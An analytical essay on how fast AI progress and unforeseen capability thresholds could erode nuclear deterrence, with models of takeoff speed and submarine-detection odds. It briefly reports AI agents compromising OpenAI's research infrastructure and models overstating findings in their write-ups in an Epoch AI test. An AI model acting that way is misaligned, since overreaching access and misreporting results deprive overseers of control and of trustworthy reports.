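# Rapid AI takeoff and unforeseen thresholds in strategic stability

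## What keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, and what is an AI takeoff?

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms in peacetime. It depends on each side's confidence that it could suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate. An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. Such rapid progress could damage a country's ability to retaliate, or lead its government to believe that such damage is coming, before anyone has had time to adapt.

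### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterring an opponent means persuading it not to act by making the consequences look too severe or success too unlikely. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation. A first strike is the opening attack in a nuclear war. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. When both sides have this capability, neither can strike first without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

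Nuclear deterrence also limits how far nuclear powers can coerce each other short of war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that publishes research and interviews on global risks, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that the US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet there are limits to what the US can force Russia to do. If the Russian government cares enough about an issue, it can raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and the outcome then depends more on each side's willingness to accept that risk than on its wealth.

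That ceiling would disappear if one side could carry out a splendid first strike, an attack that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use any. (Strategists call targeting nuclear forces rather than cities counterforce.) Governments design their arsenals so that such an attack would fail, and each type of weapon survives in a different way.

Submarines are hard to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so a hunter mostly has to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. The United States has 14 submarines that carry ballistic missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that two are usually in long-term maintenance and that the rest can carry 20 missiles each, typically with four or five warheads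 per missile. A single submarine that survived an attack could therefore retaliate with 80 to 100 warheads. Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear forces and normally has one at sea, with about 40 warheads.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which shelter under netting and bridges or in tunnels and seldom stay long in one place. The United States has none, because putting nuclear weapons on public highways was politically unworkable. Its land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations. They are protected because the silos are hard to destroy and numerous. Each of the 400 American silo missiles now carries one warhead, so an attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy one and would gain little from the exchange. A missile with ten warheads is a more tempting target. A country can also fire its silo missiles before an attack lands if it is prepared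 to launch on warning, which means acting on satellite and radar evidence that an attack is under way. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but they can scatter to other airfields or take off early, and unlike missiles they can turn back.

These weapons deter no one if the order to fire cannot reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the order. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, cites an estimate that the American network has more than 250 separate systems on the ground, under the sea, in the air and in space. In any such network, precautions against an unauthorized launch also make an authorized one slower and easier to block. Soviet leaders accepted this drawback and required the consent of at least three members of the high command for a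 launch, as Green, Long and colleagues (2017) recount in a published exchange on US nuclear strategy toward China.

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the opponent's weapons, disable NC3, intercept any missiles launched in response, or do some combination of these.

### Stability in a crisis and over the years

A government that has a second-strike capability may still not feel sure of it. The economist Thomas Schelling, a central figure in this part of the theory, saw that the fear of being attacked first could itself push a government into attacking. Schelling (1960) concluded, contrary to the older idea of disarmament, that arms control should make retaliatory forces safer and "less in need of striking quickly" to avoid their own destruction. On this view, each side gains when its enemy's weapons are secure, because the enemy can then wait instead of rushing to strike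 first.

Nuclear rivals have crisis stability when neither has a reason to shoot first, and arms-race stability when neither has a reason to build more weapons. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, James Acton (2013) treats these as one phenomenon on two timescales. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces to an attack can fire them within minutes or hours. Within hours or days it can put them on alert, as China did in October 1969 when its defense minister expected a Soviet nuclear attack, and as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Within months, it can move weapons it already has. Early in 1962, Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961, and Acton counts this among the reasons Khrushchev sent two existing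 types of missile to Cuba. Over years, a government can build new forces, and every nuclear-armed state has ended up with mobile missiles, missile submarines or both.

A government's choice among the responses on Acton's list depends partly on how much time it thinks it has. A government that expects a threat in ten years has reason to build new systems, but if it expects the same threat next month, only the dangerous options are left.

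Many strategists distrust the concept of strategic stability. Some object that countries go to war over politics, and that the technical details of missile forces matter very little. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds that Schelling had incompatible aims. In 1961, soon after co-writing a book on making mutual vulnerability safe, he sent President Kennedy a memo on Berlin. It recommended that any use of nuclear weapons aim primarily to raise the Soviet leadership's sense of risk, and only secondarily to damage the target. The United States had allies to protect and wanted its nuclear threats to be credible, which was hard to reconcile with reassuring the Soviet Union. Acton replies that stability was only ever the narrow claim that if relations collapse, for whatever reason, it is better that nobody feels pressure to fire first. That seems right, and a fast-moving technology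 would threaten stability in this narrow sense.

### How many surviving warheads are enough?

Nobody has settled how much of a nuclear force must survive a first strike to deter one, and the answer determines how alarming any given advance in AI should be.

The assured destruction school holds that beyond a certain level, more retaliation makes little difference. Its best-known version dates from the 1960s, when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to limit spending by capping the number of weapons the country needed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, his staff decided that the United States should be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the population. The magazine calls these assumptions arbitrary, and McNamara's own figures varied. Payne (2023), a critic of the doctrine, quotes him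 in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting* as asking once for 30 percent of the population, half of industry and 150 cities, and another time for a quarter of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. Others think much less is enough, because the damage from a few warheads hitting large cities would outweigh anything a government could hope to win. That reasoning supports Britain's practice of keeping a single submarine on patrol.

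The damage limitation school denies that any such level exists. In the exchange by Green and colleagues, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that damage is a continuous quantity and that any president would want to save as many people as possible. Losing two cities would be a catastrophe, but losing twenty would be far worse, so a leader who expects to lose only two will take greater risks. Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that if a crisis is a competition in taking risks, the country that would emerge "as a functioning, if brutalized, society" has the edge. That country does not need to be sure its defenses and counterforce strikes would work. Its opponent only has to believe that it might gamble on them in desperation. Kroenig also wrote that no nuclear-armed state had ever made a militarized threat to compel a state with nuclear superiority.

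Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, whose earlier article had started the argument, replied that the value of limiting damage depends on how much damage remains. They offered several possible thresholds: the point past which extra destruction adds little to the total harm, the point past which a country could never recover in anything like its present form, and the point past which it should refuse even a small increase in the chance of war in return for a less destructive one. They estimated that trying to limit damage in a nuclear war with China could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade while giving both sides reasons to use nuclear weapons early. They accepted that the ability to limit damage could be worth having against a small arsenal. They also accepted that unequal vulnerability affects bargaining, and said the disagreement was mostly about how much it does. When Kroenig developed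 his case in a book that measured damage partly by the number of cities devastated, Glaser opened a roundtable at H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, by arguing that the case still fell short.

The two schools disagree less than their slogans suggest, but the difference matters a great deal in practice. Suppose AI let one country reduce the number of warheads it could expect in retaliation from a hundred to ten. Believers in assured destruction would say that deterrence still holds, while believers in damage limitation would say that the balance of resolve has already shifted, and the country's rival might well agree that it has.

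### The nuclear setting in late 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed with missiles or at bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34, very uncertain |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
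| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China's launcher count includes 320 new silos, but the estimate assigns only about 150 warheads to them. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from its missiles, but this may be changing. The US Defense Department believes that China is moving toward launch on warning, with satellites that can reportedly spot an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, writes of three nuclear "peers", but China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have about a quarter of what the United States or Russia has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid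 heightened escalation risks* (2026).

No treaty limits any of these forces. New START, the last agreement between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* treats that date as the end of an era. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. (The table shows more partly because it includes weapons stored at bomber bases.) The loss of information may be as serious as the loss of the cap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, points out that verification gave each country information about the other's forces, and that without it planners will tend to assume the worst.

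Diplomatic efforts have produced little to replace it. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the limits, but Donald Trump turned him down. On November 19, 2026, they met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where all three reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient" and reports that there are still no arms limit negotiations in any format.

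### Takeoff and thresholds

AI already plays a role in these arsenals, though apparently a modest one. Kristensen and Korda say that it contributes to many NC3 systems, and that most observers assume it supports tasks such as predictive maintenance and training simulations while people make targeting and launch decisions. An AI takeoff would be a different kind of event and has its own terminology.

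Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff would last weeks to a year or so. Many people who expect a fast takeoff expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Experts disagree about whether that will happen. If it did, the leading country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could stop that country from getting its way.

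Nuclear deterrence is the most obvious obstacle to such a lead. Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that while deterrence holds, even very large economic and military gains from AI would not necessarily let one great power dominate another, because the weaker power could still retaliate. If AI undermined deterrence, that limit would disappear.

A strategic threshold is a capability level at which a small further gain changes what a rational opponent should do. For example, if the United States had only twelve submarines to retaliate with, an attacker who could track eleven would still face 80 to 100 warheads from the twelfth and would have no sane reason to attack. Finding the twelfth may take no more technical progress than finding the eleventh did, but it would remove the threat of retaliation. A believer in damage limitation would start worrying several boats earlier. Where the threshold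 lies therefore depends on one's school of thought, and the incentive to attack may grow gradually instead of suddenly.

A threshold can be unforeseen in two ways. In the first, planners know about a weakness but misjudge when it will matter. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that a century of science fits into a decade. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what that submarine's designers expected at the end of its life. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Everyone already knows that submarines depend on staying hidden, so only the timing would be a surprise.

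The weakness may also be one that nobody has anticipated. Pruet and colleagues give the quantum algorithms that threaten encryption and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as examples of important advances that came as surprises. If AI can make discoveries like these, some could affect nuclear forces in ways that no defense ministry has thought to guard against.

The frameworks that have kept nuclear powers at peace assume that threats take years to mature and that their targets can see them coming. The debate over damage limitation relies on the same assumption. Green and Long accused Glaser and Fetter of forgetting that every countermeasure invites another. Glaser and Fetter agreed that this would be a mistake, and asked who would win in the long run. Both sides assumed there would be time to answer each move. Pruet and colleagues observe that current security plans draw only on experience of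 historical rates of scientific progress, and that a country is less likely to strike preemptively if it believes it has time to respond. The question is whether a fast rise in AI capability could take away that time, the warning, or countries' belief that they have either. Perry World House gives a good reason for doubt, arguing that for reducing nuclear risk, the speed of AI matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it, and that they absorb new technology slowly. This fairly describes today's armed forces, but it may not hold if AI does much of the engineering and planning that makes absorption slow.

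## How fast could AI advance, and would it come in jumps?

People who disagree about whether AI will advance quickly are often answering different questions. One is how much more capable AI becomes in a year (speed). Another is whether the gains arrive in small steps or in leaps that skip the levels between (continuity). A third is how long armed forces take to start using a new capability. The answers can vary independently. For example, AI could improve enormously in a year without a single leap, and armed forces might still need a decade to make use of it.

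### The feedback loop

AI companies get better models by buying more chips, gathering more data and finding better algorithms, which produce more capability from the same hardware. People have done most of the work of finding algorithms. In an intelligence explosion, AI takes over that work. A company trains a model that can do a researcher's job and runs many copies of it. The copies find better algorithms, so the next model is smarter or needs less compute to run. The same chips can then run smarter copies or more of them, which find the next improvement sooner.

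In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish this software loop from two slower ones, in which AI also designs better chips or helps build more of them. The software loop matters most for strategic stability because it needs no new factories and a rival would have trouble detecting it.

Diminishing returns work against the loop, since researchers find the easy ideas first. A standard equation from the economics of growth puts the two forces together. With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips,

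(dS/dt)/S = c · S^(λ−β)

S is the level of software, or how much capability a given amount of hardware yields. The left side is its proportional growth rate, and c sets the starting value of that rate. The exponent λ is the return to research effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β. Since the researchers are software, doubling S also doubles the research effort. The growth rate therefore rises if λ/β is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays constant if it is exactly 1.

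The two invented cases below differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find. In both, λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of S takes six months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Time for the first doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 3 months | 12 months |
| Growth in the first year | 4.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Growth in the second year | 12-fold | 2.6-fold |
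| Growth in the third year | about 4,000-fold | 2.2-fold |

The formula that gives the 4,000 reaches infinity less than two months later. Real software would hit some limit first, so the figure should not be taken literally. During the first year, an observer would have to tell 4.6-fold growth from 3.6-fold growth to know which case applied, and no existing measure of AI progress is that precise. Growth is smooth in both cases, and in the accelerating case each doubling takes only about 16 percent less time than the one before. But a government that reviewed AI progress once a year would still see the third year as a jump.

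### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Whether λ/β exceeds 1 is an empirical question. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a report for the research nonprofit Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback loop could more than offset diminishing returns, even without more chips.

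In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and a co-author estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress means what AI has recently gained in a year from better software and more hardware combined. The estimates apply once AI can do all of AI research.

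These estimates are informed guesses. Davidson chose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and ran many simulations across the ranges. For the ultimate limits of software, he interviewed people about how far efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain. Critics objected that the true uncertainty was much wider, which he called a fair point. A wider range would give more weight to extreme explosions, but similar doubts about the other inputs could lower the estimates. Even the milder outcome would be awkward for a nuclear power, because several years of a rival's progress would arrive within one budget cycle.

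The best objection is that AI researchers learn by running experiments as well as by thinking, and experiments need chips. In the equation, research effort rises in step with S, but if the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers have to share roughly the same computing power. Extra researchers would then add less and less, which amounts to a falling λ, and an explosion could start and then stall. Eth and Davidson accept that improving algorithms often takes experiments that use a lot of computing power, and that training a model from scratch takes months. They think researchers could get around both problems, for instance by testing ideas on small models or upgrading an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Much depends on how reliably a result from a small model carries over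 to a large one, and nobody has tested that under full automation.

Data could also be a constraint. AI improves fastest through trial and error on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. An automated researcher can generate as many of these problems as it needs, but someone has to collect measurements of how sound travels under a particular stretch of ocean. For military science, the need to collect such data may be a tighter limit than chips.

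### What AI contributes to AI research now

Software has been improving quickly even though people have done most of the research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was rising about sixfold a year, doubling roughly every four and a half months. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan said outside estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

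That is good evidence that software can improve AI a great deal, but it doesn't show what would happen if hardware stayed fixed, because companies made these gains while hiring more researchers and buying more chips for experiments. Kaplan also called compute (processing power) "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it can therefore each cite different parts of his account.

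OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed look inside a company. By mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for every day of human labor. As recently as May, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

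But running time measures only effort, since an agent can run for a day and achieve nothing. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these figures.

OpenAI followed up in November with estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Those are large increases for seven months, but they may partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI cautioned that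 the figures do not isolate gains in capability. Agents also did much better at some types of work than others, succeeding 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

This unevenness limits how much the whole process can speed up. If AI did 80 percent of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times faster. At 95 percent it would go twenty times faster, and at 99 percent a hundred times, unless a shortage of chips imposed a lower limit. A company could therefore automate its research steadily for years with modest gains, then see the pace rise sharply as it automated the last few tasks. The modest gains so far are consistent with that path, but also with one where the last few tasks are never automated.

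Inventive tasks may be the hardest to hand over to AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of these models, achieving 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still did not fully match the human result.

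That result counts against the idea that full automation has arrived, and it comes from the most direct test so far of the step the feedback loop depends on. But it is a single test, and Epoch AI chose as its one target a technique that had worked and that its inventors thought worth publishing. Most human ideas would fail the same comparison. A company could also speed up without AI that invents as well as its best people, if AI takes over the engineering that fills most of their day.

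A company may also slow its own research. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it tightened security rules after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, but researchers offset about 85 percent of that drop by moving other work onto the idle chips. Restrictions on one model can delay that model considerably while slowing the company as a whole much less.

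### Do capabilities come in jumps?

AI test scores have risen in jumps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which the player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent at launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported a score of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version.

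These results are strong evidence that AI is advancing quickly, because a forecaster who assumed that such tests would last for years was badly wrong. They are much weaker evidence about whether progress is continuous. If a puzzle takes fifty correct steps in a row, a model that makes a mistake on one step in ten will solve it 0.5 percent of the time. With one mistake in a hundred, it will succeed 61 percent of the time, and with one in a thousand, 95 percent. The score jumps from almost zero to more than half even though the error rate falls by the same factor of ten each time.

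Scores also depend on how people design and run the tests. Designers choose problems just beyond what current AI can do, which guarantees a low starting score. Astra scored its 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI has no equivalent of a thermometer, on which each extra degree always means the same increase in heat. Without one, a big step in a score may reflect a small step in ability, or the reverse.

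A more intuitive measure is a model's time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months until recently. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated data, found that it was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The analysis projected that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

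Full-time forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she wrote that this already looked much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best measured horizon had risen from about five hours to about twelve between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. She did not take the twelve-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no change to a more than tenfold increase.

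AI progress is still hard to measure, even with longer tests. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a test in which a model has to recreate a program without seeing its source code. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to finish a task that the two groups thought would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If AI did make a real leap, the available tests might not distinguish it from fast but ordinary progress.

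The best evidence on continuity comes from combining many tests, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. Progress therefore more than doubled in pace but followed a straight line after the change, so the record since 2024 looks like a change of slope rather than a jump. The index has Lewis's problem like any other measure, though, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

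Reasoning models introduced another way for abilities to appear suddenly. Pruet and colleagues note that a model can fail at a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has enough computing power to reason at length. A government could then cross a threshold by spending more on running a model it already had, and rivals who had tested the same model with less computing power would not know it had done so.

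### The case for a gradual transition

Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation has made the fullest argument among strategists that AI will not advance in a sudden leap. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly from "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than some people suggest. He argues that biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are so complex and subject to chance that far greater intelligence will not bring proportionate results. Even where AI helps, scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories have to make things, so many advantages will take years to become tangible. He thinks new training methods and more varied hardware will also be necessary, which would make progress even more uneven.

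He therefore concludes that no single moment will give one country the chance to dominate the rest, and he prefers restraint and resilience to threats of sabotage. He acknowledges that "a single, profound threshold" would change this, and that leaders who merely believed in one might act rashly, though he saw little sign of such thinking in Washington or Beijing.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the view that AI advances in many uneven steps. OpenAI's agents are good at some research jobs and poor at others, and the broadest index shows no leap. But Mazarr's case for a long transition is weaker than his case for an incremental one, because many small steps can happen within a year. The accelerating example above, for instance, consists only of small steps.

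One narrow advance can make a nuclear force vulnerable, even if uneven progress makes comprehensive superiority less likely, as Mazarr rightly argues. Pruet and colleagues call systems with extraordinary abilities in a few areas "spiky AI", and give cybersecurity as an example. They place spiky AI between smooth improvement and abrupt jumps, and consider it of special interest for security. They also observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If this continues, whoever reaches one threshold first will probably be first to reach many others, which would weaken Mazarr's argument that unevenness makes a broad lead less likely.

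A different gradualist argument accepts that capabilities will rise fast. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how fast people and organizations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

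Epoch AI has some evidence of that gap from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded them as they would grade a colleague. The two best models scored 65 percent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard for an employee, including the two ranked highest on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

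These tasks come from one small research group, and when one of its researchers first tried to automate his own job, the AI failed at everything he gave it. The gap is real but narrowing. For strategic purposes, Kapoor and his co-authors' argument about institutions is more durable than the rest of their case, because it would apply even to AI that could do every task at Epoch AI.

### The delay before military use

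Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that armed forces, slow to absorb AI, were like someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. To threaten submarines, for example, a navy would have to turn a better theory of detection into working sensors, build them in large numbers, place them in the ocean and test them against submarines whose crews are trying to hide. It would also have to convince its commanders to trust the results. AI might greatly shorten the design work, but it would shorten the sea trials less.

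Some capabilities, such as a method for breaking an encryption system or finding flaws in an opponent's software, consist only of information. A government that already runs large data centers and cyber units could use such a method within days. Pruet and colleagues add that rivals might find it practically impossible to observe the discovery from outside the data center where AI made it. The years of validation and manufacturing that Mazarr describes would help protect a nuclear force against threats that require sensors or ships, but hardly at all against these methods.

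Slow institutions delay the defender as well. Suppose AI led to a way of tracking submarines, and an attacker took four years to field it while the defender took fifteen to design and build a replacement fleet. The defender would face an eleven-year window of vulnerability, the time between a threat becoming usable and the defender fielding an answer. If bureaucracy doubled both delays, the threat would arrive four years later, but the window would last twenty-two years. Delay helps only if the defender starts work on an answer before the threat is ready, which requires recognizing the threat early.

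## How can steady technical progress cause a sudden strategic change?

Even if AI improves smoothly, it could change a nuclear power's incentives within a year or two. An attack on a nuclear force has little value unless it disables almost the entire force, so most of the benefit of better technology comes from the last few improvements. A threat can also develop faster than its target can build countermeasures. A shift in relative costs can reverse which side wins an arms race, and a planner who learns to think slightly further ahead than an opponent may be able to set traps that did not work before.

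### An attack that has to succeed completely

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and a rival has the same chance, p, of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is p^10.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Average number missed | Chance of finding all ten | Chance of missing at most one | Smallest prize worth a strike, as a multiple of the damage from retaliation |
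|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 74% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 91% | 0.7 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 99.6% | 0.1 |

The last column uses a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper that compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

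Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of mounting the attack. The values in the column use the chance of finding all ten submarines for π and leave out I.

If the rival's chance of finding each submarine rises from zero to 90 percent, its chance of finding the whole fleet rises to only 35 percent. Going from 90 to 100 percent per submarine adds the remaining 65 points. At 90 percent, an attack would be worthwhile only if the rival valued the prize at nearly twice the damage it would suffer if the attack failed. At 99 percent, the prize need only be worth a tenth of that damage. That is still a great deal, but a desperate government might take the risk.

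The change can also happen suddenly over time. Suppose sensors miss 50 percent of submarines at first, and improvements halve that share every year. The chance of finding all ten then rises from 0.1 percent to 6 percent after one year, 26 percent after two, 52 percent after three and 73 percent after four. The sensors improve at the same proportional rate throughout, but within three years a plan that was almost certain to fail becomes more likely than not to work. If AI made the same progress ten times faster, the first three years of improvement would take less than four months.

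The threshold looks less sharp to someone who believes in damage limitation, the view that reducing retaliation is worthwhile even if some of it gets through. The average number of submarines missed falls by four between the first two rows of the table and by less than one after that, so most of the change comes before the rival reaches 90 percent. Missile defense also lowers the requirement, because two capabilities that are each inadequate could be enough together. If a rival at 90 percent could also intercept everything that one submarine fired, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 35 to 74 percent.

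The calculation assumes that finding one submarine makes it no easier to find another, but submarines of the same class share features such as hull shape and propulsion system. Suppose a new detection method has a 20 percent chance of working, and that if it works it exposes every submarine. If it fails, the rival uses older methods that find each one half the time. Each submarine's overall chance of discovery is then 60 percent. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding all ten would be 0.6 percent, but the shared weakness raises it to 20 percent.

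States traditionally protect against this by keeping several kinds of weapon, since a method that exposes submarines would not normally expose trucks in tunnels. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a single constellation of radar satellites could look for both the trucks and the wakes of submarines. If so, forces that look independent may share a weakness.

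Missile silos have already been through a change of this kind. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance three decades later. Suppose an attacker wants fewer than one of 200 silos to survive on average, and each warhead's result is independent. With the 1985 odds, the attacker needs 57 warheads per silo, or 11,400 in all. With the later odds, it needs three per silo, or 600, about a third of what the United States now has deployed. Guidance improved over decades, and at some point the attack became feasible, though it could still fail if the defender launched on warning.

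### A threat that matures faster than the answer

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a window of vulnerability opens. Its length is

window = (time to detect the threat + time to field an answer) − time until the threat is usable

The time to detect the threat and the time until it is usable both run from when the rival begins work. The time to field an answer runs from detection. If detecting the threat and fielding an answer together take less time than the threat takes to become usable, the answer arrives first and there is no window. The cases below are invented.

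| | Threat usable after | Defender detects it after | Answer takes a further | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15 years | 3 years | 10 years | None, with 2 years to spare |
| Fast | 3 years | 1 year | 10 years | 8 years |
| Fast and concealed | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 12 years |

The threat that quantum computers pose to encryption resembles the slow case. Peter Shor published the best-known quantum method for breaking codes in 1994. Pruet and colleagues note that the US standards agency announced a competition for replacement codes only in 2015, and that organizations would then have needed many years to adopt them. That delay was tolerable because a quantum computer powerful enough to run Shor's method was still far off.

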